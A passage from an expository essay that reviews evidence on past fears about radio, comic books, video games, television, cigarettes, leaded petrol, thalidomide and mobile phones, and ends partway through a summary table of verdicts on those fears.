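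Research on crime was thin as well. The 1941 review noted that children in juvenile court often admitted to the influence of gangster programmes, but they had an obvious reason to blame the radio. Ethel Shanas made a better comparison, between delinquent and non-delinquent boys from the same high-crime neighbourhoods. The *Classification of Educational Radio Research* reports that both groups liked much the same things, crime and mystery above all, while middle-class children liked them noticeably less. Comparing delinquents with middle-class children would therefore have shown a link between crime serials and crime that was due to neighbourhood. This is useful evidence against the fear, though it concerns the boys' preferences and does not show what would have happened to them without the programmes. The review called for much more research and mentioned a study of crime serials then under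 way at the University of Texas.

Most of that research was never done. Dennis reviewed magazines and journals from the 1930s and 1940s and found that the experts quoted in them mostly thought radio thrillers were harmless, or even good for children as a release for pent-up feelings. The experts based this view on psychoanalytic theory and had little data. Psychologists showed hardly any interest in media violence until television arrived. The reassurance was therefore about as poorly supported as the alarm. Whether radio was harmful remains unresolved, though the little good evidence available suggests it was not.

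Radio did have large political effects. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared areas with and without access to broadcasts. While the Weimar government controlled the political news, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could receive broadcasts. Once Hitler was chancellor and the broadcasts had become pro-Nazi, the effect reversed. The technology and its reach were much the same before and after, so nobody could have predicted the direction of radio's influence from exposure alone. A similar comparison would have been a good way to test American fears about children, given the gap in radio access between New Jersey and Mississippi.

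### Comic books

Few products have spread as widely among children as comic books did. Monthly sales in the United States rose from about 17 million copies in 1940 to 68 million in 1953, according to the Senate subcommittee that investigated them. In 1944, when the modern comic book was about ten years old, the sociologist Harvey Zorbaugh reported that more than nine in ten children aged 6 to 11 read comic books, at an average of about 15 a month.

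Comics took up much less time than radio. If each comic took half an hour, reading 15 a month would come to 15 minutes a day, a tenth of the time the Washington teenagers spent on radio. Children reread their comics, so the true figure was probably higher, but comics still combined a very wide reach with a modest amount of time per child. They may not have replaced much time with friends either, since Gray describes children trading comics, talking about them and acting them out with one another.

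The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham led the campaign against comic books. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), he argued that comics were an important cause of juvenile crime and that the Batman and Robin stories encouraged homosexuality, which most psychiatrists then considered an illness. He told senators that "Hitler was a beginner compared to the comic-book industry". His evidence came mainly from troubled children whom he and his colleagues had seen in clinics. He had no comparison group, a disastrous omission because so many children read comics. If nine in ten children read them, about nine in ten delinquents will have read them too, even if comics do no harm.

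A doctor from a court clinic told the same inquiry that comics did not lead normal children into crime but might make things worse for children who already had many problems. This claim is narrower than Wertham's and harder to dismiss.

After the Library of Congress opened Wertham's papers in 2010, Carol Tilley, a library scholar at the University of Illinois, compared his clinical notes with his book. In *Seducing the Innocent*, Tilley (2012) found that Wertham had manipulated, overstated and sometimes fabricated evidence. Wertham's book presents a 13-year-old called Dorothy as a truant who admired a jungle heroine, but leaves out that she had run away from home and belonged to a gang. It also merges two teenagers who were in a relationship with each other into a single patient supposedly influenced by Batman, and omits their remark that they had found Tarzan and the Sub-Mariner more appealing.

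Tilley's work discredits the most influential evidence that comics made children criminals, but it does not show that the claim was false, since someone who misrepresents evidence can still be right. Later researchers could not easily test the claim because the campaign against comics had changed what was sold. By Gray's count, thirteen states passed laws on comics, and a code that publishers adopted in 1954 soon drove most crime and horror titles off the stands. Juvenile court cases kept rising for years afterwards, which is some evidence against those titles having been a leading cause, though much else was changing. Strictly, the question remains unresolved, but the original case for this fear has been more thoroughly discredited than the case for any of the others discussed here.

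### Video games

Fears about video games have lasted much longer. *Mediaphobia*, Cashmore's short history of media panics, traces them from "arcade obsession" in the 1980s through *Doom* and school shootings in the 1990s to worries about gambling-like features, and calls this the most durable panic about any medium. In 2008 the Pew Research Center found that 97% of Americans aged 12 to 17 played video games. Kaiser Family Foundation surveys found that 8- to 18-year-olds played for an average of 26 minutes a day in 1999 and 73 minutes in 2009. Playing time rose quickly but was still less than half the time that the young teenagers in Washington had spent with the radio. About two-thirds of the players in Pew's survey sometimes played with others in the same room, so gaming did not always replace time with other people.

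The two main fears about video games were that violent games make children violent and that children play too much. An early British study by the psychologist Mark Griffiths touched on both. According to The Independent's *Is your little angel a computer killer?*, one in five of the children thought that games had made them more aggressive, and these were often the same children who counted as addicted. Children's beliefs about what made them more aggressive are weak evidence, especially when adults have been telling them that games do.

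#### Violence

Researchers who still see an effect on aggression have a good answer to the objection that aggressive children simply choose violent games. In *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression over time*, Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull (2018) pooled 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people for between three months and four years. They adjusted for how aggressive the children were at the start, and then for the other factors each study had measured. Children whose violent play was one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ) above average later scored about 0.08 standard deviations higher on physical aggression. That is equivalent to a difference of about half a centimetre in men's height. No parent would notice the effect in one child, but defenders of the finding argue that across tens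 of millions of players it could add up to many fights.

Critics think even this is too high. Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson, who also suspects a panic over social media, pooled 28 such studies in 2020 and found an effect of about 0.06, with effects closer to zero in the better-designed ones. Many of the studies rely on children to report both their games and their behaviour, which may exaggerate the link because children who are frank about one may be frank about the other. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein avoided this problem in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (2019), a study of 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15. They used official age ratings to measure each game's violence and asked parents about the teenagers' aggression. They published their analysis plan in advance and found no link between violent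 games and aggression.

The two camps now disagree over whether the effect on behavior such as pushing and hitting is very small or nil. The American Psychological Association, which accepts a small link with aggression, said in 2020 that the research did not justify blaming games for violent crime. Arrests of American juveniles for violent crimes fell by more than half between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s, while gaming spread. Other causes could have hidden a small effect in those figures, but they could not easily have hidden the epidemic of violence that people had feared. The evidence has not confirmed the fear about shootings and serious crime, and the milder claim about aggression is unresolved.

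#### Excessive play

The first surveys of excessive play repeated Preston's mistake. In the 1990s, researchers gave 148 pupils at a British school a questionnaire for a television programme, adapted from a test for addiction to amusement arcades. The Independent reported that 42% "could be properly described as 'addicted'". These surveys also relied on people's own estimates of how long they played, which are unreliable.

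Better studies take playing time from games companies' records. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Matti Vuorre and colleagues, 2022) combined such records with three surveys of 38,935 adults who played one of seven games, from *Animal Crossing* to *Apex Legends*. Following the same people over six weeks let the researchers check whether changes in play came before changes in mood. They found little or no effect in either direction, and estimated that a typical player would need to play about ten more hours a day to notice a difference. Nick Ballou and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with 703 American adults and about 140,000 hours of recorded play on Nintendo consoles. Hours played did not predict well-being, but players who felt their gaming time was worthwhile tended to be happier.

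Studies that use records of play can still lack the random assignment of an experiment. Japan had something close to an experiment during the pandemic, when consoles were so scarce that shops sold them by lottery. Hiroyuki Egami and colleagues surveyed 97,602 people aged 10 to 69 for *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022* (2024) and found that getting a console improved well-being, on average. The benefit may have been larger than usual because people were stuck at home.

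Together these results are good evidence that ordinary amounts of play do not make adults miserable. They are weaker evidence about children, since Vuorre and Ballou studied only adults, and weaker still about the few people who cannot stop playing, who may not answer a survey from a games company. The World Health Organization now recognises "gaming disorder", in which play takes over a person's life and continues despite the damage. The American Psychiatric Association, as Cashmore notes, lists it only as a condition that needs more research. A review by Matthew Stevens and colleagues (2021) estimated from the more rigorous studies that about 2% of people have the disorder. The evidence therefore does not confirm the fear that long hours would harm players in general. The claim that a small minority come to real harm is still in dispute and may well be right. Average hours are nearly useless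 for settling that dispute, because such a small minority barely affects the average.

### Refuted or dropped?

Of the four technologies, only video games were studied in a way that could refute the fears about them, partly because the alarm has lasted for some forty years. That gave researchers time to obtain company records and follow children as they grew up. Public worry about radio and comics had largely moved on to television before anyone did equivalent work. Gray thinks the research favours games, but suspects that the alarm about them faded mostly because people who had grown up playing became parents.

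Josette Frank (1949), who advised parents on books and radio for the Child Study Association, predicted in a pamphlet that people would probably accept the new media and learn to use them as they had learned to use books. People did accept them, but this does not prove that the media were harmless.

Some of the fears may also have faded because the alarm got the material removed. Johnson complained that commercial broadcasters found it safer to withdraw children's programmes than to risk offending parents, much as comics publishers later dropped their horror titles. If those programmes and comics had been doing harm, removing them would have reduced it, and the original worry would look as foolish in hindsight as if they had been harmless.

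Estimating the likelihood ratio requires cases where someone has shown that the alarm was mistaken. Radio best fits the claim that panics come with high exposure, because it reached many people, they listened for many hours, and it spread fairly quickly. But there is little evidence that radio was harmless. A sceptic who counts it as a proven panic is relying on the fact that people no longer worry about it.

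## Television: what it displaced and what followed

Television scored high on all three measures of exposure, and researchers studied its effects far more closely than radio's. It also reached some towns years before others, so researchers could compare places with and without it.

### Adoption and viewing

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed commercial television in July 1941. Within a year the government banned new stations to save materials for the war, and Americans had fewer than 20,000 working sets until the war ended. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) reports that in many areas the share of homes with a set then rose from zero to 70% in roughly five years. By 1960, 87% of homes nationwide had one.

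Whether television spread faster than radio depends on the starting date, so any comparison has to state it. About half of American homes had a set by 1954, which is slower than radio if counted from the first licences thirteen years earlier, but faster if counted from eight years earlier, when broadcasters could start building again.

Households with television watched for more than four and a half hours a day in 1950. Gentzkow gives two different figures for 1960, five and a half hours and just over five. These are household totals, so they overstate what any one person watched. *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2007) collects several small surveys of children's viewing from 1948 to 1955. The median for primary-school children ranged from 2 to 3.7 hours a day, somewhat more than children had spent on radio.

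### Where the time came from

The displacement hypothesis holds that television affects people partly through the activities it replaces, whatever the programmes contain. In the simplest version, each hour of viewing replaces an hour of another activity, and the harm depends on which activity it was. A child's marks might fall if viewing replaces homework, but probably not if it replaces comics.

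*Television in the Lives of Our Children* (Schramm, Lyle and Parker, 1961) studied ten communities in the United States and Canada. One of its comparisons, summarised by Gentzkow and Shapiro, was between two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. In the town with television, first-grade children watched for an hour and 40 minutes a day. Compared with children in the other town, they spent 35 fewer minutes listening to the radio, 33 fewer playing, 20 fewer reading and watching films, and 13 fewer sleeping. These reductions add up to almost exactly the time they spent watching television. More than half of that time came from other media and a third from play.

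The fullest early study was British, suggested by the BBC and funded by the Nuffield Foundation, a charity. In *Television and the Child*, Himmelweit, Oppenheim and Vince (1958) tested 4,500 children in four English cities in 1955, when most families still had no television. They paired each viewer with a child of the same sex, age, intelligence and social class who had no television at home, from the same classroom if possible. This left 1,854 children, aged 10 to 11 or 13 to 14. The children kept a diary of their free time for a week before anyone told them the study was about television.

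Matching could not remove every difference, because families that buy a set early may be unlike their neighbours in other ways. To check for this, the researchers tested 2,200 children in Norwich, which was getting a new transmitter, before most families there could receive a signal. A year later they compared children whose families had bought a set with those whose families had not. The future viewers had already been going to Sunday school less often before the sets arrived, so television may not explain why viewers in the four cities went less often than their matched partners.

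Himmelweit and colleagues used these comparisons to refine the displacement hypothesis. Children first gave up activities that met the same need as television but less well, a principle the researchers called functional similarity. Radio listening almost stopped. Younger children went to the cinema less, but teenagers soon went as often as before, because they went to meet friends, which television could not replace. Children also spent less time on activities with no definite purpose, but mostly kept up organised activities and outdoor play.

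Some of television's effects faded. Children read fewer books when television arrived, but after a few years viewers were reading as many as non-viewers, partly because serials had led them to read the books they were based on. Measuring displacement only in the first year would have missed this recovery.

Viewers had friends round more often and visited other children as much as before, but spent somewhat less time in casual company. Television reduced the unplanned time together that Haidt says phones have destroyed, though only slightly among these children, who had one channel and watched for just under two hours a day.

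A later test came from South Africa, whose government kept television out until 1976, by which time more than 130 countries had it, according to Rob Nixon in *The devil in the black box*. Diana Mutz, Donald Roberts and Daan van Vuuren (1993) used eight years of surveys of South African schoolchildren and found the clearest losses in other media, such as radio and films, as functional similarity would predict. When children later watched less television, they did not simply return to what they had given up.

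*How Young Children Spend Their Time*, a time-use study, also found no simple trade-off between television and other activities. Children who spent more time with other people watched less entertainment television, but children who played more watched more of it.

### A town before and after television

In 1973 a small town in British Columbia, cut off from broadcasts by mountains, was about to get its first television signal. The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues, who called the town Notel, studied it just before television arrived and again two years later, along with two similar towns that already had television. *The impact of television* (1986), edited by Williams, reports the results.

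Before television, people in Notel went to more sports events, dances and other community gatherings than people in the other towns. Two years after it arrived, their attendance had fallen. Notel's children had also done better on a test of creative thinking, but they lost that lead. Most worryingly, playground observers found that young children in Notel hit, pushed or bit one another more than twice as often as before, while the rate in the other towns hardly changed.

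These results are better evidence than a survey comparing heavy and light viewers, because the researchers measured the same town before and after television arrived. But only one town got television, so a new head teacher, a few rough families or a closed sports hall could have produced some of the same changes. Two comparison towns are too few to show how much small towns vary from year to year. The playground result is also based on only a few dozen children.

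### How staggered arrival supports a causal claim

American economists later made the same kind of comparison across hundreds of places. From September 1948 to April 1952 the FCC issued no new licences, because it had placed stations too close together and their signals interfered. Cities that already had a station kept it, while others waited years for one.

The delay was useful because simple comparisons of viewers are unreliable. Gentzkow and Shapiro showed this with American pupils' test results from 1965. Pupils who watched more television did better when the analysis adjusted for family background, such as race and parents' education, but not for wealth, and worse when it adjusted for wealth but not background. Both results were statistically significant, but neither is reliable evidence of television's effect.

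Their solution relied on the pupils' ages. Suppose that one city got television in 1948 and another in 1954. Most twelfth graders in 1965 were born in 1948, and most sixth graders in 1954. All of these pupils could have watched television from birth except the twelfth graders in the second city, who had none until they were about six. If early viewing harms learning, those twelfth graders should do unusually well. The scores below are invented.

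| City | Older pupils' average | Younger pupils' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television from 1948 | 52 | 50 | 2 |
| Television from 1954 | 49 | 45 | 4 |

The late city has worse scores at both ages, perhaps because its schools are worse, but a lasting difference like this lowers both scores equally and doesn't change the gap between older and younger pupils. Older pupils also do better in both cities, perhaps because weaker pupils have dropped out by then. Subtracting the early city's gap from the late city's removes that difference. The remaining 2 points are the estimated benefit of spending the preschool years without television. Slate explained the logic using lead poisoning as an example. If Seattle had put lead in its water in 1948 and Denver in 1952, Denver's younger children would later score worse than its older ones.

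The calculation works only if nothing else changed differently in the late cities over the same years. That assumption could fail because stations opened first in large, rich cities. Gentzkow and Shapiro adjusted for population and income, then checked that the remaining differences in timing were unrelated to pupils' family backgrounds or to trends in school quality.

Gentzkow's study of voting relied on television signals reaching about 100 miles from a city. Newton County, Indiana, had 27 people per square mile and no urban population, but it got television early because it was near Chicago. Comparing such counties with equally rural ones farther from any early station reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of city life for an effect of television.

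Because this method compares whole communities, it can detect the collective harms that Haidt describes. Other economists later applied it to Facebook's spread across American colleges. But it has blind spots:

- It misses any effect that reached every place at once. If national television changed how politicians behaved, it changed their behaviour towards towns without a signal too.
- It works only while some places are still waiting. By 1960 the late areas had largely caught up.
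- It needs records from the time. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, points out that few detailed figures on Americans' social lives survive from the 1950s, so nobody had done the same for clubs and other social groups.

### School performance

Many people in the 1950s expected television to damage schoolwork by tiring children and taking time from homework and books. Half the teachers Himmelweit and colleagues questioned named tiredness and poor concentration among television's main effects. Yet when teachers rated individual pupils' concentration, viewers did no worse than non-viewers. Viewers also kept up in their schoolwork, except for the brightest, who fell slightly behind.

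Gentzkow and Shapiro had test scores for more than 300,000 American pupils. Each extra year with television at home before school age raised average scores by an estimated 0.02 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. They could rule out a harm larger than about 0.03 standard deviations per year, but not a smaller one. Four years of harm at that limit would lower a child's score by 0.12 standard deviations, or just under two points on a test scaled like an IQ test.

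Gentzkow and Shapiro studied the lasting effect of watching television before school age, so their results don't show whether a ten-year-old who watches until bedtime does worse at school that year. *Does television affect learning and school performance?* (1986), a medical review, concluded that watching for more than one or two hours a day harmed schoolwork, especially reading. But the review relied on the kind of comparison that gave Gentzkow and Shapiro opposite answers from the same data. The evidence does not confirm the fear that television would do serious and lasting damage to young children's learning, though it leaves open the possibility of harm at later ages.

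### Violence

The evidence on violence is harder to reconcile. Notel's children became more aggressive, but Himmelweit and colleagues found viewers no more aggressive than matched non-viewers, though the researchers thought television might set off aggression in a few disturbed children. When television reached the remote island of St Helena in 1995, researchers who had filmed its school playgrounds beforehand saw no comparable rise in aggression.

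Comparisons of whole countries are weaker evidence still, because the result depends on which countries are compared. Between 1945 and 1974 the homicide rate rose by 93% among white Americans and by 92% in Canada as a whole, but fell by 7% among white South Africans, who had no television. France, Germany, Italy and Japan, however, showed no link between the arrival of television and violent crime.

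Karen Hennigan and colleagues (1982) used the licence freeze to compare American cities that got television early with those that got it late. They found no effect on violent crime, but thefts rose after television arrived. One explanation they considered was that seeing how well other people lived made poorer viewers resentful. Most characters in the British television plays that Himmelweit's team analysed were also well off. The critics, who had worried about children copying gunfights, may have overlooked the effect of showing wealth on screen.

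Official conclusions differed as much as the studies did. The US Public Health Service's *Television and Growing Up*, a report to the Surgeon General, described only tentative signs that violent programmes cause aggression, and only in some settings and among children already prone to it. A US media task force called television violence a major contributor to the country's violence, but Orben notes that the British results pointed the other way. Whether television made children more aggressive remains unresolved.

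### Voting and village life

Gentzkow found that television reduced voting. Broadcasters and politicians had hoped it would strengthen democracy, and Sig Mickelson of CBS foresaw an "infinite broadening of the democratic process". Turnout in midterm elections, when Americans elect Congress but not a president, instead fell by about 2 percentage points for each decade after television arrived. By Gentzkow's preferred estimate, this accounts for half the fall in midterm turnout outside the South since the 1950s. The size of the effect is uncertain, and different versions of the calculation put the loss by 1970 between 4 and 9.5 points. The effect on presidential elections was smaller and could be zero.

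Displacement probably explains much of this. The average household's radio listening fell from four hours a day in 1950 to just over two in 1955. In a survey of the 1952 election, people in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper, and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. They were also less able to name the candidates for their local seat in Congress. Television had replaced media that carried both entertainment and local political news, but it offered mostly entertainment.

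Radio also filled hours of the day, but it seems to have had the opposite effect from television on voter turnout. Gentzkow cites research finding that radio's spread in the 1930s raised turnout, and suggests that radio displaced less newspaper reading because people can read while they listen.

Benjamin Olken found that television and radio displaced social activity in Indonesia, where mountains block signals to some villages but not to similar ones nearby. In a survey of more than 600 Javanese villages, each extra channel that people could receive was associated with about 14 more minutes a day of television and radio combined and 7% fewer social groups in the village. With each extra channel, adults also took part in about 4% fewer kinds of group activity and trusted other people less. Olken checked this against the spread of private stations across the country after 1993. Each new channel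 lowered the chance that a person had taken part in any group over three months by 2.4 percentage points.

All the villages were building roads with public money, so Olken could test whether those with weaker social ties governed themselves less well, as many people would have predicted. Where reception was better, fewer people came to the planning meetings, but as many spoke, and no more money went missing. Television and radio had displaced part of village life without weakening governance, at least in the road projects.

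### The value of the lost time

Differences between children show most clearly why displacement is hard to use as a warning sign. Gentzkow and Shapiro used family background to estimate how much parents had read to each child before the child started school. Each year of television raised test scores by about 0.09 standard deviations for children near the bottom of that scale. For those near the top, the estimated effect was negative, though the true effect could be zero. The effects probably differed because television replaced bedtime stories in some homes and very little in others.

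The estimates for each group are imprecise, but the British study found a similar pattern by a different method. Television advanced the general knowledge of younger, less able children by the equivalent of four or five months of normal development, while grammar school pupils fell slightly behind their matched partners. In both countries, television probably helped some children and may have set others back.

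A measure of displacement that only counts minutes would treat these children alike. To use it as evidence of harm, researchers would also need to know what each group gave up and how much good it was doing them. Finding that out takes nearly as much research as measuring the harm directly, which makes the test much less useful as an early warning.

It is also hard to say whether the alarm about television proved right. The best evidence of harm concerns turnout in midterm elections and participation in village groups. Some people in the 1950s worried that teenagers would desert their youth clubs, and the results from Notel and Indonesia give that fear some support. But the loudest alarms were about violence and schoolwork, and few people expected television to keep voters at home. The fall in turnout therefore does not show that the alarm was right, and the number of hours people watched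 did not indicate that turnout would fall.

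## Cigarettes, leaded petrol and mobile phones, with a count of all the cases

Fears about physical harm are easier to judge than fears about novels or television, because doctors can count tumours and birth defects. They also include confirmed fears, which are necessary for calculating a likelihood ratio and are rare in the history of the media.

### Cigarettes

Counting nonsmokers, American adults smoked an average of 54 cigarettes each in 1900, or about one a week. The average peaked in 1963 at 4,345, or about twelve a day, according to the National Academies' *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (2007).

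This growth was enormous but slow. About half of American adults smoked by 1950, according to PBS's *Cigarettes*, so cigarettes took about fifty years to spread as far as radio did in eleven. They replaced cigars, chewing tobacco and snuff but took very little time from other activities, since people could smoke while they worked or talked. Cigarettes, the subject of the twentieth century's most famous justified alarm, therefore score high on scale but low on speed and displacement.

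Alarm about cigarettes did not rise with their use, either. Around 1900, when few Americans smoked cigarettes, campaigners blamed cigarettes for crime and feeble minds, and about fifteen states banned their sale at some point. By the 1940s those laws were gone, and advertisers boasted about how many doctors smoked Camels.

Meanwhile lung cancer, once rare, had become common. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* reports that some British figures for the disease rose about fifteen-fold. People reasonably attributed the rise to better diagnosis or to car exhaust, which men breathed more than women did. Cars had spread as dramatically as cigarettes, so nobody could tell from exposure figures which of the two was the cause.

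In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men in hospital for other reasons. Nearly all of them smoked. Only two of the cancer patients had never smoked, against 27 of the others. Because there were so few non-smokers, the amount the men smoked was more revealing, and twice as many men smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day in the cancer group than in the other group.

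Patients who suspect a cause may misremember their habits, so Doll and Hill next asked healthy people about their smoking and waited to see who fell ill. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* reports that 40,701 British doctors took part. Because the doctors described their smoking before they fell ill, it is hard to argue that the disease influenced their answers. The study produced the steadily rising death rates that Hill later used in his lecture.

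Ernst Wynder, who published a similar American study in 1950, later recalled that the relative risks were so large that the paper "included no statistical testing". He also stressed that there was a group who had never smoked, in the passage quoted by *Can yesterday’s smoking research inform today’s shiftwork research?*. Such a group existed even in Britain, where 80% of men smoked in 1950, according to *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005).

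The number of cigarettes a person smokes is only a rough measure of dose, and hours of screen time are probably an even rougher one. Law, Morris and colleagues (1997), in *The dose-response relationship between cigarette consumption, biochemical markers and risk*, measured traces of smoke in men's blood. Men who smoked more than 40 cigarettes a day had levels 35% lower than their cigarette count implied, because they inhaled less from each one.

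### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after handling the compound, some of them in violent delirium.

Lead had been a known poison since antiquity, and several scientists warned that the danger went beyond the factories. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in 1925 that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Collingridge described this dilemma half a century later. A government committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and in 1926 found no good grounds for a ban, but it recommended further studies in case longer exposure proved harmful. The government left most of that research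 to the industry, and by 1936 about 90% of American petrol contained lead.

Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry funded, was the leading expert for the next thirty years. He found lead in people who had little to do with cars and concluded that a certain amount was natural and safe. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had used lead to date the Earth, kept finding lead contamination in laboratory samples, and in 1965 estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount. Patterson saw that the people Kehoe had taken as normal had been breathing and eating the same pollution as everyone else. Geoffrey Rose later described the same problem with soft water in Scotland.

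Patterson had shown the scale of exposure to lead but not what it did to people. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician, studied the effects by collecting children's milk teeth, which store a record of the lead a child has taken in. In 1979 Needleman and colleagues reported that children with high lead levels scored about four points lower on IQ tests than children with low levels, after adjusting for differences between their families. Teachers who had not seen the results also rated more than 2,000 pupils, and the share they called distractible or disorganised rose with the amount of lead in the pupils' teeth.

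Defenders of lead replied that less able children might swallow more paint and dust, a form of reverse causation. Later researchers met this objection by measuring children's lead levels in infancy and testing them years later. When Bruce Lanphear and colleagues (2005) pooled seven such studies, the damage per unit of lead was greatest at the lowest levels. The clean-up provided another check, as the lead in American petrol fell by about half between 1976 and 1980 and the average level in people's blood fell by 37%.

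Henderson was right because he knew that lead was poisonous and that engines would spread it through the streets. The adoption figures had little to do with it, since anybody could have predicted a similar spread for a harmless additive.

### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sedative safe enough to buy without a prescription. By common estimates, as many as a million West Germans, less than 2% of the population, were taking it regularly by 1961. Far fewer were at risk, since the drug damages an embryo only during about two weeks early in pregnancy.

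A single tablet taken in that period could be enough to harm the fetus. About 10,000 children worldwide were born with missing or shortened limbs and other defects, and many died as babies. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, warned the company that the drug was the likely cause, and the company withdrew it in Germany within two weeks.

In 1961, a parent who used exposure intensity to decide what to worry about would have chosen television over thalidomide. Thalidomide's harm was detectable because the injury was so unusual. Most doctors had never seen a child born with hands attached at the shoulder, so a few dozen cases in one city were enough to make them look for a cause. The drug might still be on sale if it had instead made ten thousand children slightly slower readers.

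### Mobile phone radiation

The fear that mobile phones cause brain cancer involves the opposite combination of very high exposure and, so far, no confirmed harm. *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization’s programme* (Elwood and Karipidis, 2026) dates the start of mobile phone use to 1987. More than half of New Zealanders had a mobile by about 2000, and almost all had one by 2006. About 80% of people worldwide now own one.

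In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed the radiation from phones as a possible cause of cancer, partly because of the Interphone study of 13 countries. Interphone found no higher risk among phone users overall, but it found more glioma, a type of brain cancer, among people who had spent over 1,640 hours on calls, equivalent to 27 minutes a day for ten years. The researchers cautioned that people with brain tumours might overestimate their past use.

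A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization (WHO) covered 63 studies and found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. Ken Karipidis led the review and Mark Elwood also took part, so their later account of it is not independent. They rate confidence in the finding as moderate, which is normally the highest rating for studies of this kind.

Cancer registries offer a simpler check, because the national rate of a disease should rise when nearly everyone takes up a product that causes it. Elwood and Karipidis report that glioma became slightly rarer among New Zealanders aged 10 to 69 between 1995 and 2020. Those figures exclude a 15% increase in risk across all users, even if tumours take twenty years to appear. *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use* reports that American rates of most brain tumours were also stable while mobile phone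 subscriptions rose to 361 million, more than one per person.

Later work has prolonged the debate without overturning the 2024 result. Another WHO-commissioned review, *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, found high-certainty evidence in 2025 that the radiation causes gliomas and a rare heart tumour in male rats. It relied heavily on a single American experiment. ARPANSA's *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026) explains that German government scientists then combined comparable experiments and lowered the certainty from high to low. Their estimated effect for heart tumours was still well above zero, but extremely imprecise.

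Two experiments have since weakened the animal evidence further. ARPANSA's *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026) describes these attempts to reproduce the American result by exposing rats to fifty times the whole-body limit for the public. Neither found a significant increase in tumours, although with 70 exposed rats each they could have missed a small rise in a rare cancer. ARPANSA, Australia's radiation protection agency, employs Karipidis.

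The remaining critics make two main points. *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* argues that the reviews are too flawed to prove safety. The evidence is indeed poor for several other illnesses. Kundi and Hutter (2026), in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies*, suggest that phones make existing tumours grow faster instead of starting new ones. Cases would then appear at younger ages, so a large effect should have shown up in the New Zealand figures.

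The evidence therefore does not confirm the fear of brain cancer, though a small or very slow effect remains possible. Public alarm has outlasted much of the evidence for it. Pappas reported in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* that in September 2026 the US health department asked people who believed phones or Wi-Fi had harmed them to send in their stories.

The same phones are at the centre of the alarm about teenagers' mental health. Their rapid spread supports both fears equally, so it cannot justify either one.

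### How often official alarms prove false

In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged cases of regulators acting on imaginary dangers, a charge that opponents of precaution often make, and judged that only four were false alarms. Hansen and Tickner name the four in a later chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*: a 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting of corn for fear of a crop disease.

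By the chapter's own table, only 28 of the 84 alarms concerned real risks, and 32 were undecided, including mobile phones. In 11 cases no regulator had acted. In another seven the people alleging a false alarm had looked at only part of the risk, and in six the remedy threatened to create new risks. Counting only the cases with a clear answer on whether the danger was real, four of 32, or one in eight, were false alarms.

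How the researchers found the cases matters more, because it gave them a sample of complaints about regulation. They searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts, and most examples came from a handful of books, several by critics of environmental rules. The sample is good evidence that such complaints are often wrong or premature, but it cannot show how often alarms in general are false.

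Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the study labelled some risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating cautious official assumptions as facts. The objection has some merit, since the study's list of real risks includes the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate alongside asbestos and second-hand smoke.

The rate is even less useful for media fears, because the method could hardly ever classify one as a false alarm and so cannot estimate how many were. To count as a false alarm, a case needed both official action and at least 67% confidence that the danger did not exist. Large studies found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, but that scare fails the first condition because no government withdrew the vaccine. The complaints about radio thrillers would mostly fail it too. Comic books would meet the first condition,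 since several states restricted them, but would fail the second because nobody ever settled whether they did harm.

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a fairer sample, 31 health warnings about technology that had caused public controversy between 1948 and 1971. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that he judged 18 true and 13 false. That false-alarm rate of 42% is a more believable starting point for physical products, though even this sample includes only warnings that became news.

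### The count

The nine technologies with enough history to judge gave rise to fourteen distinct fears.

| Technology | Reach | Time or dose | Years to mass use | What it displaced | Fears and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | About 15% of central Europeans could read well enough in 1770 | Unknown | Many decades | Unknown | Suicide and immorality: unresolved |
| Radio | Over half of US homes by 1931 | Children: 2–3 hours a day | 11, to half of homes | Mostly unknown | Bad nerves and crime: unresolved |
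| Comic books | Over 90% of US children aged 6–11 in 1944 | About 15 comics a month | About 10 | Probably little | Crime: unresolved |
| Television | 87% of US homes by 1960 | Children: 2–3.7 hours a day | 8 after the war, to half of homes | Radio, play, reading, some sleep | Lasting damage to schoolwork: not confirmed. Aggression: unresolved. Emptier clubs and groups: unresolved, with some support |
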